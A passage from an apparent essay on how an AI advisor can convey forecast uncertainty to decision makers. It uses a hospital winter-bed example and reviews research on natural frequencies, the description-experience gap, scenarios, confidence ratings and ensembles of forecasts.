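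The benefit can be large. In a Berlin experiment, 100 adults and 100 children aged 8 to 11 were given problems that required them to revise a probability in light of evidence. Adults who read percentages solved 18% of the problems, while those who watched an experimenter deal out cards one by one solved 79%. Children solved 3% and 53%. But the deck contained exactly the right proportions and every card stayed on the table, so participants could count a complete set. Winters drawn at random from the hospital's forecast may not match the forecast's proportions.

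Results on investments are mixed. In *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience* (2015), participants read about the returns of financial products, made a choice, and then drew random returns from the same distributions. They understood the products better afterwards and switched to riskier ones without later regretting it.

*Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?* (Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff, 2024) found almost no effect in four studies with 3,804 people. Participants divided £100 between a deposit paying 0.83% a quarter and a stock. In the first study, the stock returned 2.16% a quarter on average, with a standard deviation of 7.42%. In the second, it also had a 2% chance each quarter of losing about 70%, which gave the deposit the higher average return. Participants learned about the stock from a written description, a density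 plot, single simulated outcomes, or simulated outcomes that accumulated in a chart. A control group received none of these.

In the first study, the tool made no difference to how much people invested. In the second, people new to the task put 47% of their money into the stock after reading the description and 52% to 56% after using one of the other tools. People who had already invested for 20 quarters put in 40% after reading the description and 48% to 54% after using one of the other tools.

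Lejarraga and colleagues conclude that the description was better at revealing the rare loss. However, the description they quote doesn't mention a 70% loss. It gives expected final values of £115.43 for the stock and £117.91 for the deposit, so a reader could prefer the deposit without thinking about a crash.

Participants' estimates suggest that none of the tools conveyed the tail. Participants estimated how many times out of 100 an investment of £100 in the stock would have lost money after five years. Their average answers barely differed between the studies, at 38 to 40 in the first and 37 to 41 in the second, depending on the tool. The returns imply that the true figure rose from about 13 in the first study to 41 in the second, because the second included a possible crash.

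### Reading about a disaster and sampling one

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* uses as an illustration an experiment in which people chose between losing 3 for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. This choice resembles the hospital's contract with the clinic, which also offers a small certain cost in place of a rare large one. Among people who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned the odds by pressing buttons that produced random outcomes.

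People who read about a rare event often choose as if it were more likely than it is, while people who learn about it by sampling outcomes often choose as if it were less likely. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap. Wulff and colleagues combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and almost disappeared when both were risky. Hertwig and Wulff reported an average gap of 13.3 points for events with a probability of 5% or less.

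The main cause is that people stop sampling too soon. They took a median of 20 draws, and in 36% of cases at least one possible outcome never came up. If managers each drew 20 winters from the hospital's forecast, about nine in ten would never see a peak above 180 beds. But a smaller gap remained even when people saw outcomes in nearly the right proportions, so longer simulations would narrow the gap without closing it.

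Either method can therefore bias a decision maker's response. A manager who reads about the 0.57% may overreact, and one who samples will probably underreact or miss it. Offering both may not solve this, because experience often outweighs description when people have both. Warnings also have more influence at the start of a decision than after a run of safe outcomes.

Managers also draw on their own experience. After 20 winters, 45% of managers in hospitals like this one would never have seen a peak above 160 beds. The advisor should expect these managers to discount its 4% estimate, and might point out that 20 winters without such a peak are quite compatible with it.

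### When to cut the power

Electricity companies sometimes shut off a line in dry, windy weather, because a live line that blows down can start a wildfire. Matzen, Stites and colleagues studied this decision in *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, an experiment with 192 people recruited online. Participants had to shut off a circuit if they thought the wind would exceed 50 miles per hour. They began each of 34 rounds with one forecast, drawn as a line on a chart, and could add up to 19 more. The share of the 20 forecasts that crossed 50 miles per hour varied from 0% to 100%, and participants knew they could treat this share as the probability.

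Extra forecasts were free for most participants. They earned 5 cents for a correct decision, paid 2 cents for a shutdown, and lost 10 cents if they left the circuit on and the wind crossed the threshold. If the chance of crossing was *p*, they earned an average of 5*p* − 2 cents by shutting the circuit off and 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* cents by leaving it on, so shutting it off earned them more on average when *p* was above 35%.

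These participants typically looked at five or six forecasts, and more when the outcome was in doubt. Whether they saw the highest, the lowest or a middling forecast first made no significant difference. Other participants paid 1 cent for each extra forecast, and their rewards and penalties were larger to compensate. They bought far fewer forecasts, and many decided after seeing only the first. When that forecast was the lowest, they shut off the circuit significantly less often than when it was the highest or a random one.

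For one more cent, participants could have seen the opposite extreme and so the whole range. Among people who had to pay and saw the lowest forecast first, those who hardly ever bought another left the circuit on in 69% of the rounds in which the wind crossed the threshold, compared with 34% for the rest. Their average bonus was minus 15 cents, compared with 81 cents for the rest. Only 19 of the 144 participants who saw forecasts in a fixed order described the pattern correctly.

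Matzen and colleagues doubt that a small cost would deter real grid operators. But hospital managers might read only the first line of a message, so an advisor should not open with the best case and leave the worst case for an attachment.

The experiment is less informative about very rare disasters because, with its payments, a 5% chance of wildfire never justified a shutdown. If a wildfire cost 100 times as much as a shutdown, and correct decisions earned no bonus, the break-even chance would be 1%. A participant who looked at six of the 20 forecasts in random order would then have a 70% chance of missing the only one that justified a shutdown.

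### A hundred winters are not enough

All these formats pass on the advisor's tail, which may be wrong, and outcomes take a very long time to expose the error. An event with probability *p* needs about

ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*)

independent trials for an even chance of happening at least once. For a peak above 180 beds, that is about 122 winters. Hertwig and Wulff make the same calculation for a vaccine side effect that occurs in 2 out of 10,000 children. A doctor would have to give 3,466 injections for an even chance of seeing it once, and 23,024 to be 99% sure.

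Suppose a rival advisor uses the bell curve and puts the chance of a winter peak above 180 at 0.07% instead of 0.57%. A century with no such peak has a 57% chance if the first advisor is right and a 94% chance if the rival is, so it would favour the rival by less than two to one. The Brier score hardly helps, since the first advisor's expected advantage is only 0.000025 per winter even if its forecast is exactly right.

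An AI advisor can test its extreme quantiles by pooling the results of thousands of forecasts. Out of 1,000 outcomes, about 5 should lie above its 99.5% quantiles. If its tails are too thin and the true rate is twice as high, it will still see 5 or fewer about 7% of the time. The test is usable, but it assumes that the outcomes are independent and that the advisor makes similar errors on different subjects. Outcomes at a thousand hospitals in the same flu season are correlated, so they provide closer to one observation's worth of evidence than a thousand.

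The far tail also depends heavily on events that the advisor left out. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a neighbouring hospital closes and sends 60 patients at the peak, whether or not there is a new strain. Adding this to the forecast raises the chance of needing more than 150 beds only from 7.7% to 8.5%, but it raises the chance of needing more than 200 from about one in 3,000 to one in 630.

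## How can an advisor convey what depends on what?

Suppose the hospital shares its reserve of beds with a second hospital in the next town. Both have the same forecast distribution, their peaks fall on the same day, and they want to run out of beds in no more than one winter in twenty. Each would need 157 beds on its own. The number they need together depends on how likely they are to have high peaks in the same winter, which neither forecast includes.

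If the two peaks were unrelated, 278 beds would be enough for the two towns together in 95% of winters, because a bad winter in one town would usually be an ordinary winter in the other. But a new flu strain would probably reach both towns. If it always reaches both or neither, and the peaks are otherwise unrelated, the towns need 304 beds to be covered in 95% of winters, and 278 beds would run out in 13% of them instead of 5%.

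The advisor could add the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. Here it is 0.63, but knowing this helps little. A planner who combines it with the means and standard deviations, and assumes bell curves, arrives at a reserve of 285 beds, which still runs out in 11% of winters. The correlation is an average over all winters, whereas the reserve runs out only in winters when the strain has hit both towns. To get the right number of beds, the planner needs the joint distribution, or at least the part of it that concerns the strain.

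Treating linked events as separate has had much worse consequences in court. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* (Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss, 2024) describes the case of Sally Clark, whom a British court wrongly convicted of murder after two of her babies died. Sudden infant death kills about one baby in 8,500. The court heard that the chance of two such deaths was one in 72 million, which is the first figure multiplied by itself. This is correct only if the deaths are independent, but a family that has lost one baby this way is more likely than others to lose a second. The multiplication was one of several errors in the case, and Clark spent three years in prison.

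### A thousand winters

In January, demand at the hospital passes 120 beds before any laboratory has tested for the new strain. The manager wants to know how likely it is that the strain has arrived. The September message may have contained everything needed to work this out: a 25% chance of a new strain, an 84% chance that demand passes 120 beds if it arrives, and a 2.3% chance if it doesn't. The manager can combine these with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence:

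P(strain | above 120) = (0.25 × 0.841) / (0.25 × 0.841 + 0.75 × 0.0228) ≈ 0.925.

Few hospital managers will do this during a busy January, so the advisor can give the same information as counts. Out of 1,000 winters, the new strain arrives in 250, and 210 of those need more than 120 beds. Another 17 winters need more than 120 beds without the new strain. So demand passes 120 beds in 227 winters, and the strain has arrived in 210 of them, or about 93%.

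| | More than 120 beds | 120 beds or fewer | All winters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New strain | 210 | 40 | 250 |
| No new strain | 17 | 733 | 750 |
| All winters | 227 | 773 | 1,000 |

Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies because they resemble what someone would collect by keeping records. A frequency tree splits the 1,000 winters into 250 with the strain and 750 without it, then splits each group by the number of beds needed. The manager can use the same counts to answer other questions. For example, if demand never passes 120 during the winter, the chance that the strain came anyway is 40 out of 773, or 5%.

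Counts work this way only if they keep the groups in proportion. "84 in 100 winters with the strain, and 2 in 100 winters without it" also uses counts, but it leaves out how common the strain is. If the strain came in one winter out of 100 instead of one in four, those two rates would not change, but a peak above 120 beds would mean only a 27% chance of the strain.

### Counts against percentages

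In experiments on this format, participants give a probability that the message never states, so the experiments are a narrow test of whether people can answer questions the advisor didn't anticipate.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 15 such problems to 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. One problem concerned breast cancer, which affects 1% of the women screened. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is 7.8%, but in earlier research 95 out of 100 physicians estimated it at between 70% and 80%. In counts, 8 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer and a positive result, and 95 have a positive result without cancer, so 8 of the 103 women with a positive result have cancer.

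Students solved 16% of the problems when the information was given as percentages and 46% when it was given as natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage counted an answer as correct only if it was right to within rounding and the student's written working showed a valid method. In a later experiment with four medical problems, medical students solved 7% with percentages and 45% with natural frequencies, according to *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that qualified doctors got 46% correct with frequencies.

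Diagrams help further. Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, gave 111 medical students four problems each, as text or as a tree diagram. The median time for a correct answer was about three minutes with a frequency tree and ten minutes with percentages in a text. Very few students answered correctly when given percentages in a text, however.

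The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis that combines 90 comparisons from 30 papers, as described in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016). *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026), a review of the field, gives the averages from the version published in 2017.

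| Source | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), text | 16% | 46% |
| Binder and colleagues, text | 6% | 42% |
| Binder and colleagues, tree diagram | 22% | 60% |
| McDowell and Jacobs, average without visual aids | 4% | 24% |
| McDowell and Jacobs, average with visual aids | 26% | 47% |

Natural frequencies multiply the success rate by six on average, but three-quarters of people still fail. The strict scoring somewhat overstates the failure rate, because a manager who answered "roughly 90%" would be marked wrong, but many errors were large. The most common error in the Salzburg experiment, found in 14% of all answers, was to give the chance of both things happening instead of the chance of one given the other. In the hospital example, that would mean answering 21% instead of 93%.

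As with charts, readers may not notice which format they understand better. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody interpreted the test results correctly when they were given as percentages, and almost 30% did when they were given as frequencies, but people rated the two formats about equally useful.

Calling a percentage a share of winters doesn't turn it into a natural frequency. In a second, much smaller experiment with 15 students, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that "80% of women with cancer" worked no better than "an 80% chance". In the first experiment, stating the two percentages that the answer requires raised the success rate from 16% to 28%. For the hospital, these would be "a 22.7% chance of more than 120 beds" and "a 21% chance of both a new strain and more than 120 beds".

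### Why counts help, and why most people still fail

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that the mind evolved to handle counts better than percentages, because people and animals have always learned from events they could count, whereas percentages became common only in the 19th century. Their critics think counts help by showing which group is part of which. Psychologists call this the nested-sets account, and it implies that a percentage should work just as well if the reader can see that the 21% is part of the 25%. Both sides agree that counts require less arithmetic.

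Some evidence in Fenwick and colleagues' review supports the critics. In one training study, students learned from diagrams with either frequency wording or "chance" wording, and both groups later solved about the same share of problems, 64% to 74%. In another, medical students used diagrams that already showed every relevant number, and they found the right one 73% of the time with probabilities and 80% with natural frequencies. The gap between formats is therefore much smaller when a diagram shows both the structure and the results of the arithmetic, at least for readers who know the subject.

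A third explanation in the same review is that this kind of reasoning is largely a learned skill. Medical students who spent an hour learning to turn percentages into frequency trees solved 47% of problems two months later, while those who had learned Bayes' formula solved 16%. An hour of this training may be worthwhile for a manager who reads a forecast every autumn.

Schooling can also make counts harder to use. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many people converted the counts back into percentages and then got stuck on the harder calculation. The German students they have in mind had practised probabilities for years, and many probably didn't see counting as quite proper mathematics. An advisor could prevent this by adding up the 227 winters itself, so that the decision maker has only one division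 left to do.

*Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found that, among 342 American students, frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers. The readers who most need help therefore benefit least from the format. For them, the safest course is for the advisor to state the answer to any conditional question it can foresee ("if demand passes 120 beds, the new strain has almost certainly arrived") and to include the counts for other questions.

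Counts don't help with every question. Stegmüller and colleagues asked 335 students for the chance of two things happening together, such as having cancer and testing positive. Students did better with percentages than with natural frequencies when the information came as text or in a two-by-two table like the hospital's. They did better with frequencies only when given a more elaborate tree, which branches from both events. One likely reason is that a percentage in a table is already the answer, while a reader of counts has to pick the right two numbers. The scoring also required both counts to be exact, so a student who wrote "160 out of 200" instead of "160 out of 10,000" got no credit. The hospital's advisor can avoid the problem by printing "210 (21%)" in the cell.

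Frequency trees also grow quickly. A tree for one disease and ten yes/no clues needs 2,048 counts at its lowest level, and one with 20 clues needs over two million. If a hospital wants to consider the strain, the vaccine, a strike and the closure of a neighbouring hospital together, the advisor has to leave something out.

### One forecast for each "if"

A table of conditional forecasts keeps only the conditions that matter most and gives a short forecast for each.

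| If ... | Chance of this | Median peak | 80% quantile | 95% quantile | Chance above 150 beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no new strain arrives | 75% | 100 | 108 | 116 | almost none |
| a new strain arrives | 25% | 140 | 157 | 173 | 31% |
| nobody knows yet | | 104 | 125 | 157 | 7.7% |

When the laboratory confirms the strain, the manager switches from the bottom row to the row above it. A manager who distrusts the advisor's 25% can weight the first two rows differently, but could not do so with only the bottom row.

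The advisor chooses conditions by judging what the manager is likely to learn. A good condition changes the forecast a lot, has a reasonable chance of happening, and becomes known while there is still time to act. The strain meets all three requirements. The weather on the day of the peak may also change the forecast, but the manager learns it too late to act, because the beds are already full.

"If" can also refer to something the manager does, in which case a joint distribution built from past winters may give the wrong answer. Suppose the manager asks how many beds the hospital will need if it postpones routine operations. Hospitals tend to postpone operations when they expect a bad winter, so past winters with postponed operations probably had higher demand than winters without. Someone could wrongly conclude from those records that postponing operations increases the need for beds. The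 advisor needs to estimate the effect of postponing with everything else, including the flu, held the same. It should also make clear which kind of "if" each row refers to.

### Scenarios

A scenario is a conditional forecast told as a story. One for the hospital might begin when a new strain reaches the country in November. The vaccine protects poorly against it, nurses fall ill along with the patients, and by mid-January the hospital needs 140 beds with fewer people to staff them.

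Unlike a row in a table, this shows the manager why demand would rise, what else would go wrong at the same time and in what order, and which early signs to look out for. The ward managers can rehearse it. The advisor can also describe a course of events that it takes seriously but can't put a number on.

The best-known argument over scenarios concerns the Bank of England. The Bank repeatedly failed to foresee how far inflation would rise after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, as City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* recounts, and in 2023 it asked Ben Bernanke to review its forecasting. Until then, its published forecasts had centred on a most likely path for growth and inflation, with a fan chart around it. Bernanke's April 2024 report advised the Bank to stop highlighting that path and turn to scenario analysis, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to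 shift to scenario analysis*.

Bernanke found that fan charts added little to what the Bank could say directly. He also argued that they had weak conceptual foundations and that the public gave them little attention. One weakness is that a fan whose width reflects past errors can't allow for a shock unlike anything in the past, such as the pandemic of 2020. A scenario can describe such a shock if someone thinks of it.

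The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all twelve of the review's recommendations. Outside economists were more divided. Aikman and Barwell collected their replies in a book, *The Bernanke Review*, which discusses the fan chart, the scenarios and questions Bernanke had left open, such as whether the Bank should publish the interest rate path its policymakers prefer. Continuum Economics' *BoE Forecast Report* objected that the central banks of the United States and Sweden already used alternative scenarios and had made similar forecasting errors.

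That objection is weaker than it sounds, because scenarios are mainly meant to tell people about uncertainty and shouldn't be expected to make the central forecast more accurate. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) reports that the Bank's inflation forecasts had in any case been accurate by the usual standards, even with the large recent errors. If so, the Bank's main problem was how poorly it had prepared the public for a large error.

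Some evidence favours fan charts. In the second experiment by McMahon and colleagues, 1,600 people in the UK saw an inflation forecast, gave their own expectations, learned how far off the forecast had been, and then saw a new one. People shown a point forecast at first kept their expectations slightly closer to it than people shown a fan chart did. But after a miss, their expectations shifted considerably more, especially when inflation had moved away from its target. McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy because the forecaster gives up a little influence at the start and protects their credibility later.

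The experiment did not test scenarios, so it can't settle whether Bernanke was right. That question was still open in July 2026, when the Bank published the results as a working paper by one of its economists and three outside colleagues. The paper doesn't represent the Bank's policy. A bank or a hospital's advisor could also use both approaches together by drawing a separate fan for each scenario.

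### The trouble with a good story

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, but often more believable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this by describing an invented woman, Linda, who is outspoken and studied philosophy. As a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Many people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

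Some critics blame the wording, since people may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, in which case their answer is reasonable. But Stegmüller and colleagues point to another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems that avoids this difficulty. A die has four green faces and two red ones, and people bet on which sequence will turn up somewhere in 20 rolls. One option is red, green, red, red, red, and another is the same sequence with a green in front. Most people prefer the longer one, since it has more green and so looks more like what the die would produce. But the longer sequence can't turn up without the shorter one, and at any given point in the rolls it is only two-thirds as likely.

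The hospital's manager could make the same mistake. "A new strain arrives, the vaccine fails and demand passes 150 beds" may seem more likely than "demand passes 150 beds", because it explains how the shortage would come about. The advisor can try to prevent this by giving counts. If the vaccine fails in half of the winters when demand passes 150, the advisor can write that demand passes 150 in 77 winters out of 1,000, and that about 39 of those follow this story. The reader then sees the story as part of the larger group. It is uncertain whether this works reliably. Stegmüller and colleagues reviewed experiments in which people were asked how often something happens instead of how probable it is. People made fewer conjunction errors in some of the experiments, but in others it made no difference.

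Scenarios can do harm even when people don't have to judge their probability. Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal found that best-case and worst-case stories about demand could worsen people's forecasts and production decisions. The same could happen at the hospital, whose decision about beds is much like a manufacturer's decision about stock. A manager given a best case of 85 beds and a worst case of 200 might take something like 140 as a sensible middle, whereas the advisor's median is 104.

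### Adding probabilities

Many forecasters prefer to leave probabilities out of their scenarios. A story in which the strain arrives on 20 November and demand peaks at 140 beds has almost no chance of coming true exactly, so any probability has to apply to a wider group of outcomes, such as all winters with a new strain. The probability also matters little for some purposes, such as rehearsing a bad winter to test a hospital's emergency plan.

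But a manager who has to decide how many beds to pay for will assume a probability if the advisor doesn't give one. Suppose the advisor describes an ordinary winter and a winter with the new strain. The table shows what the manager would conclude from three versions of the message, assuming that a manager given no probabilities treats the two scenarios as equally likely, and one given no ranges treats 100 and 140 beds as exact.

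| What the message gives for each scenario | Beds for a 5% risk of running out | Chance above 150 beds |
|---|---|---|
| A range but no probability | 166 | 15% |
| A probability but no range | 140 | 0% |
| A probability and a range | 157 | 7.7% |

The second version looks careful but is more dangerous, because a manager who staffs 140 beds has mistaken the most likely outcome in the worse scenario for the worst outcome overall. That manager will run out of beds in about one winter in eight. If a missing bed costs nineteen times as much as a spare one, the average cost is a fifth higher than with 157 beds.

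Scenarios with probabilities and ranges contain the same numbers as the table of conditional forecasts, plus an explanation. The explanation makes them persuasive, which can help or mislead the manager, so it seems wise to put the numbers first and describe each scenario at about the same length. If the bad winter gets three vivid paragraphs and the ordinary one gets a sentence, the manager may well think the bad winter is the forecast.

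### Samples and maps

Tables and scenarios cover only the conditions that the advisor chose. The advisor can let the reader choose the conditions by supplying a joint sample, a long list of simulated winters, each with a value for every quantity. One row might have no new strain, a peak of 97 beds and 20 nurses off sick, and the next might have a new strain, a peak of 152 beds and 65 nurses off sick.

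Suppose that more than 60 nurses are off sick at the peak in 40% of winters with the new strain and in no others, which makes 10% of winters overall. Suppose also that, among winters with the strain, whether this happens is independent of the number of beds. A manager with separate forecasts for beds and nurses might multiply 7.7% by 10% and expect both problems together in about 8 winters out of 1,000. If the manager instead filters a sample of 1,000 rows for both problems, about 31 rows will match. The manager can use the same sample to check any other combination of the quantities in it, including ones the advisor never considered.

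The list is too long to read, so the manager needs a spreadsheet or has to ask the advisor to do the counting. It also has too few rows when the condition is rare. About 77 of the 1,000 winters have a peak above 150 beds, which is enough to estimate how often nurses are short in such winters to within about 11 percentage points either way. Only about six have a peak above 180, and nurses could easily be short in one of those or in four by chance. The advisor can draw more winters, or draw extra ones from the range that interests the manager.

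Pictures can show a pattern across many simulated winters without any filtering. For several hospitals in a region, the advisor could draw a map for each winter and colour each hospital by how full it is. Hospitals that run short together would change colour together from one map to the next.

*Evaluating judgment of spatial correlation in visual displays of scalar field distributions* (Zhao and Berger, 2025) tested whether people notice this kind of pattern. Its 88 participants looked at coloured maps of invented data, in which the values inside one oval region rose and fell together. Half the participants saw ten maps side by side for ten seconds. The other half saw an animation, a form of hypothetical outcome plot, that showed 30 maps twice in the same time. Participants then estimated how often they had noticed a region that stood out, and painted it on a blank canvas.

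People noticed large regions more often with side-by-side maps than with the animation, while the two displays worked equally well for small regions. But people painted the region more accurately after the animation, mainly because those who had seen side-by-side maps put it slightly in the wrong place. Its size and angle were about equally accurate with either display. When the correlation was weak, people noticed the region more often on maps that ran from purple through green to yellow than on maps in shades of blue, though they also tended to paint it too small.

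For the region's hospitals, side-by-side maps look like the better choice, since a planner knows where the hospitals are and mainly needs to notice that they fill up together. But every set of maps in the experiment contained a correlated region, so Zhao and Berger could not measure how often people see a correlation that isn't there. A planner who looks at ten winters drawn at random may well see a pattern that arose by chance. The advisor can guard against this by printing the relevant count beside the maps. For the two hospitals that share a reserve, both peaks pass 120 beds in 177 winters out of 1,000, compared with the 52 expected if the two were unrelated.

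## How should an advisor say how far its own distribution can be trusted?

Nearly all of the hospital's risk above 130 beds comes from the 25% chance of a new flu strain. Suppose the advisor based that figure on the past 16 winters, four of which brought a new strain. A long-run rate of 10% or 40% could also have produced four in so few winters. So the advisor has to convey both the spread of outcomes in its forecast and its doubt about the model behind that forecast.

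*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models put uncertainty into words, similarly distinguishes between data uncertainty, which comes from randomness, and model uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is best. More data can usually reduce model uncertainty.

People use probabilities to describe both randomness and their own ignorance. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes asking people for the probability of heads before he flips a coin, and again after he has flipped it and peeked. Most hesitate and then repeat "50–50", although the only uncertainty left is their own ignorance. He sometimes uses a two-headed coin, so even their first answer depended on trusting him.

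### Doubt that vanishes from the forecast

An advisor can include its doubt in the distribution itself by making a forecast for each plausible rate and averaging the forecasts, with more weight on the more likely rates. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, describes methods that combine several models' forecasts into a single predictive probability in this way.

| Chance of a new strain each winter | Chance above 150 beds | Beds for a 5% risk of running out |
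|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1% | 140 |
| 25% | 7.7% | 157 |
| 40% | 12.3% | 163 |
| One of these three, all equally likely | 7.7% | 157 |

The last row is the same as the row for 25%. That is correct if the manager is planning for one winter and accepts the three rates as equally likely, and the doubt then makes no difference.

Doubt about the rate does affect the answers to other questions. The chance that no new strain arrives in the next ten winters is 6% if the rate is definitely 25%, but 14% if it is equally likely to be 10%, 25% or 40%. The doubt also affects how much the advisor should learn from each winter. After a winter with a new strain, an advisor with those three possible rates should raise its forecast for the following winter from 25% to 31%. An advisor certain of the 25% rate should keep its forecast the same, just as someone who draws a heart from a full pack of cards, puts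 it back and shuffles should still expect a heart 25% of the time. A manager who has only this winter's distribution can't tell which of these cases applies.

Other doubts do widen the distribution. If the advisor's estimate of ordinary demand could be off by about 10 beds in either direction, its 90% interval widens from 85–157 beds to 79–159. The upper end hardly moves because the curve for flu winters was already wide, but the chance of a peak above 180 beds rises by more than half, from 0.57% to 0.92%.

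A single distribution is easy to act on because the manager can still look up the quantile that fits the hospital's costs, but it doesn't show how much of its width comes from doubt about the model. Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) warn in *Uncertain About Uncertainty* that combining this doubt with the forecast's other uncertainty makes the forecast less transparent, which may reduce trust. They also note that researchers had not tested how people reason with the combined forecast.

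### Dots with a confidence rating

Padilla and colleagues tested the alternative, which is to state the doubt separately. In their first experiment, 90 people recruited online played a Red Cross manager who had to protect alpacas in Peru from the cold. Each forecast was a 20-dot quantile dotplot of the night's low temperature. As in the road-salt experiment, acting cost $1,000 and a missed freeze cost $6,000, so sending blankets was worthwhile when the chance of a freeze was above about 17%. Every dotplot had a standard deviation of 2°F, so the chance was that high whenever the central forecast was below about 34°F.

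Participants made 12 decisions from the dots alone, then 36 more with a line of text saying that the forecasters had high, medium or low confidence in the forecast. With the dots alone, participants took somewhat more risk than was best. They became more cautious as the stated confidence fell, and when it was low, they were more cautious than the dots justified.

Even a "high confidence" rating made people more cautious than no rating did. Practice may explain part of this, because all the decisions without a rating came first. The comparison between high, medium and low ratings is more reliable because those forecasts came in random order.

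Some extra caution makes sense if low confidence means that the true spread is wider. With a standard deviation of 3°F instead of 2°F, the best cutoff would be about 1°F higher. But participants couldn't tell from the rating how much wider the spread might be, so they had to guess. About half of them moved their cutoff by less than 1°F between no rating and low confidence, while 17 of the 90 moved it by more than 2°F. People therefore interpret the same confidence rating differently, as they do the word "likely".

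Doubt about the model does not always justify more caution. If a forecast gives a 60% chance of freezing, that doubt should usually move the figure towards 50%, which weakens the case for blankets.

A second experiment, with 90 people, varied both the spread of the dots and the rating. Participants were more cautious when the spread was wider, as they should have been. The rating had a smaller effect than in the first experiment, perhaps because the chart showed the spread, while the rating was only text. Depending on the spread, between 32% and 41% of participants were less cautious with a low rating than with none, though some of them may have answered erratically.

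When participants rated how trustworthy the forecasts were, their answers followed the stated confidence and hardly depended on the spread. This is encouraging, because a wide forecast can be reliable. Padilla and colleagues recommend giving a confidence rating alongside the distribution whenever possible. Explaining what the rating means in beds would also help the hospital.

### Seven forecasts instead of one

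The advisor could also show a separate distribution for each plausible model and leave the manager to decide how to combine them. If a temporary ward costs 10% of the loss it prevents, it is worth opening when the chance of a strain is 40% but not when it is 10% or 25%. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out that a set of distributions alone can leave a decision maker undecided, because no action may be best under all of them.

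Decision theorists disagree about what to do when forecasts differ and there is no reason to prefer one. Averaging treats the forecasts as equally likely, but having no reason to prefer one doesn't show that they are. The average also depends on how many forecasts someone happens to collect. A fourth model that also gave a 10% chance of a new strain would lower the average from 25% to 21%, even if it was a near copy of one already in the set.

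A more cautious rule, called maximin, picks the action whose worst expected result is least bad. It protects the hospital if the most alarming model is right, but can waste a lot of money if it isn't. A compromise between the worst and best cases is to act on

*w* × (chance in the worst forecast) + (1 − *w*) × (chance in the best forecast),

where *w* is the weight on the worst forecast.

Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, estimated *w* from people's choices in a version of the alpaca task. The penalty was $5,000, so blankets were worth sending when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The 156 participants each made 18 decisions using single forecasts, then 12 using forecasts from seven agencies. For those 12, some participants saw all seven cumulative curves, and others saw a p-box (probability box), which shows only the outer bounds of those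 curves. Sarma and colleagues expected the seven curves to encourage averaging and the bounds to draw attention to the worst case.

In a second experiment, 142 people saw 20 curves, 19 of them clustered near one bound and one alone near the other.

| What participants saw | Estimated weight on the worst forecast |
|---|---|
| Outer bounds only | 77% |
| Seven evenly spread curves | 74% |
| 19 curves near the worst case, one near the best | 86% |
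| 19 curves near the best case, one near the worst | 36% |

The bounds led to practically the same caution as the seven curves. A hospital manager who gave three-quarters of the weight to the worst forecast (12.3%) and the rest to the best (3.1%) would act as if the chance of a peak above 150 were 10% instead of 7.7%.

The results for clustered curves are more worrying. When one pessimistic forecast stood apart from 19 more optimistic ones, about 39% of participants gave it so little weight that they were probably ignoring it. Ignoring it is reasonable if the 19 are independent, but an AI advisor can easily produce 19 forecasts by running nearly the same model 19 times, and they would all share its mistakes. If none of them allowed for a new strain, the manager might dismiss the only forecast that did. A p-box prevents this by showing only the bounds, so it looks the same however many forecasts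 lie near each edge.

When given a single forecast, the same participants typically started sending blankets only at a 31% chance of freezing, although 20% was enough to justify sending them. This reluctance to pay for blankets partly offset their caution about the choice of forecast, so a researcher who looked only at the final decisions could have missed both. Participants also earned no money from the decisions with several forecasts, though they didn't know that.

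Some people shown several forecasts don't combine them. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, ran two experiments with 500 people each. Many tried to average the forecasts by eye, while others chose a single forecast. Some relied on accidental features of the chart, such as the point where two curves crossed.

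An advisor can also give nested sets of forecasts, from broad to specific. Roussos, Frigg and Bradley illustrate this in *Making Confident Decisions with Model Ensembles*, using hurricane models for insurance pricing. The hospital's advisor could give 7.7% as its best estimate of the probability of a peak above 150 beds, and 3% to 12% as the range it considers plausible. The manager could use the best estimate for cheap decisions and check that expensive ones still make sense across the range.

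### What a crowd of lines reveals

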